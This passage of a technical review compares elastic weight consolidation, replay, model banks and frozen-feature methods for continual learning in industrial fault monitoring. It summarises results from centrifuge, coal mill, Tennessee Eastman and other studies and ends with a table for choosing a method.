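A centrifuge experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology isolates the effect of the penalty better. In *Dynamic grey box modeling of decanter centrifuges via continual learning*, Zhai, Reppich and colleagues (2026) modelled a decanter centrifuge, which spins solid particles out of a liquid. A neural network predicts two correction factors for a physical model, which then predicts how much solid ends up in the sediment and how much stays in the liquid. The researchers trained the network on 124 data sets with unground limestone, then connected a grinding mill that made the particles steadily finer.

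The program checked for new conditions every 30 seconds. It counted a sample as new if the prediction was off by more than 5% or if the distribution of particle sizes had shifted enough. After every four new samples it retrained the network, using online EWC with a decay factor of 0.9. This happened 23 to 27 times in the first experiment. The researchers then tested the updated models, without further training, on a second experiment at twice the rotation speed. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points of solids by weight:

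| Model | First experiment, sediment | First experiment, liquid | Second experiment, sediment | Second experiment, liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 7.17 | 1.73 | 9.92 | 0.86 |
| Plain retraining | 1.56 | 0.16 | 7.42 | 1.09 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| EWC, λ = 5 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 2.98 | 0.41 |
| EWC, λ = 500 | 5.50 | 1.44 | 5.81 | 0.63 |

Plain retraining tracked the liquid best while the process was drifting. But when Zhai and colleagues ran the finished model on the first experiment again, its predictions for the first 30 minutes were far off, and it also did poorly on the second experiment. With elastic weight consolidation at λ = 1, the model forgot less, and its error in predicting the second experiment's sediment was about a fifth of that from plain retraining. At λ = 500 it barely learned anything new, as expected from the theory.

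The comparison isolates the effect of the penalty because nothing else changes, but it is small. The researchers compared three values of λ on the same two experiments used for the reported results, so the advantage of λ = 1 may be partly due to chance. The model also predicts a process variable and does not raise fault alarms. Zhai and colleagues warn that faulty measurements could trigger unnecessary retraining and degrade the model, although EWC limits how far each update can move the important weights.

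### Neural networks for faults and product quality

In *Continual Learning of Fault Prediction for Turbofan Engines using Deep Learning* (2020), Maschler, Vietz and colleagues applied EWC to a neural network that predicts faults in jet engines. The overview *Continual Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2023) explains that legal and technical obstacles often stop companies from collecting all their machine data in one place, so a network has to learn from one data set after another. According to Zhai and colleagues, the network could learn from small subsets of the turbofan data in turn with less forgetting, but its performance fell when the tasks differed greatly in complexity.

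*Regularization-based Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Discrete Manufacturing* (2021) compares several penalty methods on sensor records from metal forming, where a change of product counts as a new mode. On real battery-wear data, online EWC did best among such methods, but all their results depended strongly on the tasks.

In another experiment, on motor data, networks had to learn a new type of fault from only 5 or 10 examples. A network trained to compare new samples with a few examples of each fault consistently beat EWC, plain retraining and an unchanged network, by up to 19 percentage points of accuracy. Unlike monitoring, this task needs labelled faults. EWC protects the weights used for the old classes but doesn't help a network learn more from a few new examples.

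Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Semisupervised Learning of Echo State Network for Quality Prediction*, trained an echo state network with EWC to predict product quality as a plant switches modes. The internal connections of this recurrent network are random and fixed, so training only fits the output weights. This suits EWC, because there are few parameters to protect and a direct formula gives their best values. The network also learns from samples without quality measurements, which are expensive to obtain. They report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a rig that carries air, water and oil together. Predicting quality well in an old mode does not guarantee a low false alarm rate there, because a systematic error that barely affects the prediction can still exceed a tight control limit.

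### How strong the evidence is

The evidence on fault alarms in process plants comes almost entirely from one group. Jingxin Zhang and Donghua Zhou co-wrote all three studies of PCA and slow features, which all use coal mills in Chinese power stations. The first two also appear to use the same three temperature faults. The Stuttgart work on engines, the Karlsruhe work on a centrifuge and the echo state network study are independent of that group, but they address different tasks. The field is young. *Incremental Learning-Enabled Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou also co-wrote, describes itself as the first review devoted to updating fault-diagnosis models step by step.

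The five experiments with the most detailed results compare as follows:

| Experiment | Sequence | Compared with plain retraining? | Compared with training on all modes? | Were old-mode faults tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-EWC, simulation | Mode 1, mode 2, mode 1 | Yes | Yes, with mixture models | Yes |
| PCA-EWC, coal mill | Three modes | Yes | Unclear labels | Only in a similar mode |
| Slow features with EWC | Three modes | Yes | Yes, with mixture models | Yes |
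| Adaptive monitor, coal mill | Two or three coal periods | No | No | Probably, after the first coal returned |
| Centrifuge | Gradual drift, 23–27 updates | Yes | No | No, prediction only |

No process monitor in the table learned more than three modes in sequence, which is too few to test whether approximation errors accumulate or whether the growing importances make the model too stiff to learn. The modes were also similar. The simulated modes were identical after scaling, and the third mode in the mill resembled the first. Zhang and colleagues state in all three studies that their method needs similar modes, and in the PCA-EWC study they recommend retraining or transfer learning when a new mode is completely different. The experiments therefore cover the conditions in which EWC should work best.

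Within those conditions, there is reasonable evidence that EWC reduces false alarms after an update. It did better than plain retraining in the PCA-EWC mill test, the retests of old modes with slow features and the centrifuge test, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on which statistic the engineers use. The evidence that EWC is the best remedy is much weaker, because mixture models trained on all modes often did about as well on those modes, and none of the five experiments compares EWC with replay.

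A plant with archived data could run the missing comparison itself by testing EWC against the usual baselines of plain retraining, replay and joint training. The replay baseline, using a few hundred stored samples, would show whether EWC's penalty has any benefit over simply keeping some old readings.

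## When another method serves better than EWC

EWC monitors require the modes to resemble each other, according to their developers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) add in *An efficient multimodal attentional principal component analysis* that an unfamiliar mode can ruin a penalty-based monitor. They call such methods "greatly limited in practical applications" because plants keep entering new and different modes.

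### Why the modes must be alike

With the penalty, training stops where the pull of the new data equals the pull of the springs:

∇L₂(θ) = −λF(θ − θ*)

*Affect and Effect* notes that when EWC training converges, the gradient on the new data is zero only if λ is zero or the two modes share the same optimum. Otherwise the new mode keeps some avoidable error, which grows with the distance between the optima. If a model has one parameter, both losses have a curvature of 1, and the optima are a distance D apart, then with λ = 1 the parameter stops halfway between them. Each mode's loss is then D²/8 above its minimum, so doubling the distance quadruples the excess loss. Changing λ lowers one mode's loss but raises the other's, and their total is smallest at λ = 1.

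Differences between the two modes' best parameter values cause trouble only in parameters that both modes rely on. Two modes can therefore run at very different loads and still be similar, if the correlations between sensors stay much the same after rescaling. For a quick check, engineers can rescale healthy samples from the new mode and compute their SPE with the old loading matrix. If the average SPE hardly rises, the old matrix may work without an update. In the two-sensor monitor, it rises from 0.01 to 0.72, so those modes are far apart.

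The coal mill had both similar and dissimilar modes. Zhang, Chen and Hong (2023), in *Monitoring multimode nonlinear dynamic processes*, studied outlet-temperature faults in three successive modes. The mill burned one coal in mode 1 and another in modes 2 and 3. After an unprotected refit on mode 3, their monitor raised false alarms on 73.6% of healthy samples from mode 1 and 0.4% from mode 2, which used the same coal as mode 3. PCA-EWC, a simpler linear monitor with the EWC penalty, had false alarm rates of 38.9% and 0%. In this mill, the penalty was unnecessary for mode 2 and still left too many false alarms in mode 1.

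A change of coal does not always have this effect. In the separator fault tests, mode 3 also used a new coal, yet PCA-EWC's false alarm rate stayed below 3% on both earlier modes.

### The study of brain signals

*Affect and Effect* tested EWC where successive tasks differ strongly. A small convolutional network had to classify a person's emotion from electrical activity recorded on the scalp, and each new person counted as a new task. The study used two data sets: DREAMER, with 23 people who watched film clips while wearing a cheap 14-channel headset, and SEED, with 15 people and 62 channels. The network trained on about four fifths of the people one after another, with 30 passes over each person's data, and was tested on the rest. The whole experiment was run with five random seeds.

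| Data set and method | Final accuracy on people learned | Backward transfer | F1 score on unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER, plain retraining | 29.7% | −51.9 points | 0.22 |
| DREAMER, EWC | 34.9% | −24.4 points | 0.25 |
| SEED, plain retraining | 52.4% | −29.9 points | 0.46 |
| SEED, EWC | 52.2% | −14.3 points | 0.44 |

EWC halved forgetting on both data sets, but final accuracy rose by only five points on one and not at all on the other. Part of this reduction in forgetting is an artefact, because the penalty kept the network from learning each new person well and so left it less to forget. Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses did no better than EWC in final accuracy on DREAMER and somewhat worse on SEED. On unseen people, none of the three methods reliably beat plain retraining. The gradients for successive people often pointed in opposing directions, as expected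 from the balance equation. Results also depended on the order of the people in training. When the researchers shuffled that order on SEED, EWC's score on one unseen person ranged from 0.32 to 0.59.

These numbers don't transfer to a plant. The network classified scalp recordings, which are much noisier than thermocouple readings, and its training labels were self-reported. The experiment also used the empirical Fisher with decay, so a better importance estimate might have helped. The closest industrial case is probably a fleet, where one monitor moves from machine to machine and each machine behaves differently. One mill that alternates between two coals is a milder problem. But the conflict between modes does carry over. If two modes need different values in the same weights, no importance estimate will let the network fit both.

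### How replay works

Replay keeps a small set of old samples and mixes them into later training. The loss becomes

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + Σₖ wₖ L̃ₖ(θ)

where L̃ₖ is the average loss on the stored samples of mode k and wₖ is the weight of that mode. EWC's penalty is a quadratic guess at the old loss that holds only near θ*. L̃ₖ is the old loss itself, measured on fewer samples, and it holds anywhere. Its error comes from sampling and does not grow as the parameters move, which is why replay can drop the similarity condition. It can't make a model bigger, so a monitor too small for all its modes still has to split the error between them.

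The 2023 monitor by Zhang and colleagues works as follows:

1. After training on a mode, pick one normal sample at random and store it.
2. Draw another sample and compute its cosine similarity, |xᵢᵀxⱼ| / (‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖), with every stored one. Store it only if all the similarities are below a threshold, which was 0.9 for the simulated tank heater. Continue until no samples remain.
3. When a new mode begins, collect normal data and scale each mode's samples with that mode's own means and standard deviations.
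4. Stack the stored and new samples and refit the whole model on them.
5. Set the control limits from the scores of the combined data.

This kept 74 to 79 samples per mode for the tank heater (under 8% of the data) and 34 to 318 per mode for the coal mill (3% to 22%).

Cosine similarity is a questionable way to choose which samples to store. It compares only the directions of two samples, so an ordinary reading and one three times as extreme in the same direction count as duplicates. In the two-sensor monitor, nearly all healthy readings lie along one line, and the rule could store at most six of them, mostly from near the centre, where noise determines the direction. With many noisy sensors, the rule discards too few samples. On the Tennessee Eastman process, with 31 variables, it kept at least 1,918 of the 1,920 samples in every mode.

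Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal continual learning for process monitoring*, group each mode's samples with k-means clustering, which finds a set number of centres that lie close to the data, and store the real sample nearest to each centre. This kept 16 to 62 samples per mode, under 4% of the data. They also tested 40 randomly chosen samples, averaging the results over 200 repetitions. Random selection gave excellent results on Tennessee Eastman. On the tank heater it detected slightly fewer faults than clustering, and in the newest mode of the coal mill its false alarm rate was 12.9%, against 5.7% with clustering. A random sample is good enough for a first attempt.

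Twenty stored samples would have almost no influence beside a thousand new ones, so the same method gives them weights. It estimates the probability density p of the old mode from all N of its samples before discarding them, and gives stored sample i the weight

qᵢ = N p(xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(xⱼ)

The twenty readings have weights that add up to N, so together they count as much as the thousand readings they replace. A stray reading gets little weight because p is low where it lies.

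Storing a few hundred samples per mode is safer than storing 20. A variance estimated from 20 independent samples has a standard error of about 32%, compared with about 14% from 100 and 6% from 500. Twenty samples also can't span 31 directions and are too few to estimate a 99% limit reliably. Engineers should also store the old limits, means and standard deviations, computed from the full record. The published procedures rescale the stored samples by their own statistics, but samples chosen for variety have a different spread from the mode they represent.

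Stored samples need more care when the model depends on their order. The 2023 monitor predicts each reading from the previous ones, but its selection rule picks single samples in random order, and the refit then treats neighbouring rows as consecutive in time. Storing short runs of consecutive samples would avoid this. For plain PCA, engineers can refit P from each mode's means and covariance matrix (54 numbers per mode for the mill) instead of the old samples.

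### Replay against EWC on three plants

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2025 monitor to drop the similarity requirement. It uses a simpler form of the attention mechanism found in language models, comparing each scaled sample with 16 to 66 reference points, called keys, and turning the similarities into shares that add up to 1. These shares replace the sensor readings as the model's variables. The monitor then looks for combinations of shares whose past values predict their current values well. One statistic measures the prediction error, and the other measures what the combinations leave out. The number of keys is deliberately large to leave room for later modes. Each refit reuses old samples chosen by cosine similarity.

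The researchers took four modes in sequence on each plant: the simulated tank heater, the Tennessee Eastman process, and the coal unit of a 1,030 MW power station. After the fourth update they retested all four modes. The table gives the false alarm rate averaged over the modes:

| Test | Replay with attention | Replay without attention | PCA-EWC | Synaptic intelligence penalty | Mixture of local models |
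|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank heater, level fault | 3.0% | 0.8% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| Tank heater, temperature fault | 2.7% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 27.3% | 0.2% |
| Tennessee Eastman, fault 11 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.3% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Tennessee Eastman, fault 14 | 1.3% | 0% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Coal unit, separator | 0.8% | 2.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 33.8% |
| Coal unit, feeder | 0.3% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 22.0% |

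PCA-EWC detected at least 96.8% of faulty samples on average in each test, so its weakness is false alarms. Replay with attention had fewer false alarms in all six tests and detected at least 98% of faulty samples. The column without attention gives a fairer idea of what replay adds, because that monitor is linear like PCA-EWC, though it also models time. It had fewer false alarms than PCA-EWC in five of the six tests, but in the level test it detected only 77% of faulty samples in the newest mode.

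PCA-EWC may have started at a disadvantage. It kept 85% of the variance here, against 95% in the original study, which leaves fewer spare directions for new modes, and the published settings list no λ for it. Its false-alarm rate in mode 3 also looks worse than it is. After the third update, it raised false alarms on 41.18% of healthy feeder samples in that mode (348 of 845), but an attention model trained on mode 3 alone had the same rate. Operators intervened by hand during that record, and both monitors probably reacted to the intervention. The attention monitor with replay had a rate of 0.47% there, but the 2023 replay monitor had 33%, so replay alone doesn't prevent these false alarms.

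Replaying old data also mattered on a motor test rig. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions*, trained a fault classifier at two loads and let it keep learning from unlabelled data at four loads in turn. Their method stored 100 old samples per fault type and load, plus a queue of up to 1,024 recent samples. When the classifier trained on the queue without the old samples, its accuracy on one fault, a rotor running off centre, fell to between 43% and 53%. Some of that loss may not be forgetting, since the classifier was learning from labels it had predicted itself.

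### Combining replay with a penalty

The weighted, clustered replay of Zhang and colleagues is half of a hybrid. The other half is a synaptic intelligence penalty, applied in an unusual way. The optimizer first takes an ordinary step on the new and replayed data, and then moves each parameter part of the way back to its old value:

θᵢ ← (1 − rᵢ) θᵢ + rᵢ θ*ᵢ, with rᵢ = √ω_old,ᵢ / (√ω_old,ᵢ + √ω_new,ᵢ)

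Here ω_old and ω_new are the parameter's importances to the earlier modes and to the current one. Since rᵢ always lies between 0 and 1, the correction can't overshoot, and there is no λ to tune. Average false alarm rates after the fourth mode were:

| Test | Hybrid | Replay only, cosine selection | Penalty only, sparse PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank heater, temperature fault | 0.5% | 3.8% | 5.5% |
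| Tennessee Eastman, fault 17 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Tennessee Eastman, fault 19 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Coal unit, feeder | 1.6% | 21.6% | 5.5% |

The hybrid of replay and a penalty did best on the tank and the coal unit. The penalty-only monitor caught 65% of faulty samples on the tank, too few to be useful, but on Tennessee Eastman it had the fewest false alarms and detected about as much as the others. The four Tennessee Eastman modes have very different product mixes, so a penalty can work even when modes look very different on paper. The three monitors use different underlying models, and nobody tested the hybrid without its penalty, so these results don't show whether the penalty helped. Engineers who can store a few hundred samples should try replay alone before adding a penalty.

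### A separate model for each mode

A model bank cannot forget, so its performance depends on choosing the right model. The mixture in the first table is a bank that infers the mode from the readings, and its results show how much a wrong choice can raise the false alarm rate. On the separator, that rate was under 1% in the first two modes, 80% in the third and 54% in the fourth.

Using the wrong model can also hide faults. A second bank, a Gaussian mixture that Zhang and colleagues tested on Tennessee Eastman fault 17, caught 96% of faulty samples in mode 2 when it covered two modes. When they refitted it to include a third, it caught 5.7%, probably because another component scored the faulty readings as normal. The same can happen with the two-sensor monitor. If a bank scores each reading with both models and uses the lower score, a mode-1 fault that pushes readings along the mode-2 line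 raises no alarm, because the readings look like normal mode-2 operation.

Neither mixture received the mode labels, although the researchers had them. The researchers also trained an attention model on each mode alone and tested it on that mode, which gives a rough estimate of how a bank with known modes would have done. These single-mode models had an average false alarm rate between 1.2% and 1.9% in five of the six tests, compared with 4.3% to 10.5% for PCA-EWC. In the sixth test, the feeder, they averaged 10.7%, nearly all from the record with the manual intervention. Replay with attention did better than the single-mode models on Tennessee Eastman and the coal unit and worse on the tank. A bank is a strong choice if operators can tell which mode the plant is in, and it needs no old readings.

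The usual objection about computing time and storage is weak for a plant of this size. The mixture model took 28 seconds to train on all four Tennessee Eastman modes, and the complete training data fit in 2 megabytes. The model scored 1,920 samples, four days of process data, in under five seconds.

The main weakness of a bank of separate models is an unseen mode. Until engineers fit a model for it, the bank either raises alarms continuously or falls back on the nearest model. The new model also learns nothing from the others.

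### Fixed features with a small memory per mode

Another way to avoid forgetting is to leave the network unchanged. A frozen feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, and the monitor stores typical lists for each mode. It then scores a new sample by the distance from its list to the nearest stored list. Most of the evidence for this method comes from photographs of manufactured parts, with each product treated as a mode.

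Weatherly and Lin built such a detector, DINOSaur, on a network of 21 million parameters pretrained on general images. It stores features by position in the picture and compares each patch only with stored patches from nearby positions. To choose which product's memory to use, it averages a whole-image feature over each product's training pictures and picks the product whose average is closest to the new picture's feature. On a standard set of 15 products learned in sequence, its AUROC was 0.968. PatchCore, an older detector that also uses pretrained features, reached 0.925 with 100 replayed images per product, and the best method designed for continual inspection reached 0.798. Adding a product took under 30 seconds on a small embedded computer and required about 7 megabytes of storage.

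DINOSaur's forgetting measure on those products was 0.000 because its old memories never change. An old score could drop only if a picture were sent to the wrong memory. The comparison did not include EWC. The benchmark shows that good frozen features can beat elaborate protection against forgetting, but when Weatherly and Lin rotated, shifted and warped pictures of magnetic tiles more strongly from task to task, every method fell to an AUROC near 0.5.

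Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026), in *InCLAD*, test nine detectors on 17 sequences from five data sets, the longest with 27 products. They order the products from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and at random to measure how much the order matters. They rank difficulty using detectors trained on each product alone, so no continual-learning method influences the ranking. PaDiM, one of the three detectors with the best average scores, fits a Gaussian distribution at each image position to features from a pretrained network.

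Sensor data have no equivalent of a network pretrained on millions of photographs, because every plant has its own sensors. With only a few sensors, the scaled readings can serve as the fixed features. The monitor then stores one covariance matrix per mode and computes T² over all directions as the score, which amounts to a model bank that needs very little storage and computation. For a large plant, engineers could train an autoencoder on the first few modes together, freeze its encoder and store a few hundred encoded samples per mode. They would have to test that monitor with artificial faults, since a frozen encoder may discard the variation that would reveal a later fault.

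### What EWC still offers

EWC needs no stored readings, which matters most when a customer owns the data or a contract requires deletion. *Affect and Effect* gives privacy as a main reason to want such methods. With a running penalty, EWC's memory use also stays constant as modes are added.

EWC saves memory over replay only after many modes. For the autoencoder with 52 sensors and 34,000 weights, EWC stores two numbers per weight, which take up as much space as about 1,300 old samples. If replay keeps 100 samples per mode, it needs more memory than EWC only from the fourteenth mode on, and by then EWC's growing stiffness would be a bigger problem than memory use.

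EWC also leaves the plant with one model, so nobody has to decide which set of parameters applies. A new mode that resembles an old one starts from useful parameters, which helped a lot in the slow-feature tests with few new samples. Replay can help a new mode in the same way. On the feeder, the 2023 monitor had a false alarm rate of 47.7% in mode 3 when trained on that mode alone, and 0.7% when also trained on stored samples from the first two modes.

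### Choosing a method

The choice usually depends most on whether the plant may keep old readings and whether it can tell which mode it is in. At Zhoushan, the coal schedule helps to identify the mode, so a bank is the natural starting point, and EWC would have to perform better to replace it. EWC fits best where the old data are gone, operators cannot reliably identify the mode, and the plant expects only a few, similar modes. If the answers below favor different methods, the choice should depend on how serious a missed fault would be.

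| Question | Answer | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the plant keep old readings? | Yes | Replay, or stored covariance matrices for plain PCA | Old samples measure the old loss directly, however far the parameters move |
| | No | Model bank if the mode is known, otherwise EWC | Both store only parameters, and the bank forgets nothing |
| Are the modes similar? | Yes | EWC or replay | One set of parameters can suit all modes, and old modes help when new data are few |
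| | No | Model bank, or replay into a larger model | EWC's error grows with the square of the distance between the optima |
| How many modes are expected? | Two or three | Any of the methods | EWC has little time to stiffen, and a bank stays easy to maintain |
| | Many | Model bank, or replay with a fixed number of samples per mode | EWC's importances accumulate and its errors on early modes add up |
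| Can the plant recognise the mode online? | Yes | Model bank | Each mode keeps its own tight limits |
| | No | One model with replay, or EWC if the modes are alike | A bank that picks the wrong model raises false alarms or hides faults |
| How costly is a missed fault? | Very | Model bank with modes confirmed by operators, and an inspection when a mode is unknown | A single model for several modes accepts a wider range as normal, which can hide small faults |
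| | Less than frequent false alarms | One model with replay | It had the fewest false alarms on the coal unit, and no wrong choice of model can trigger more |
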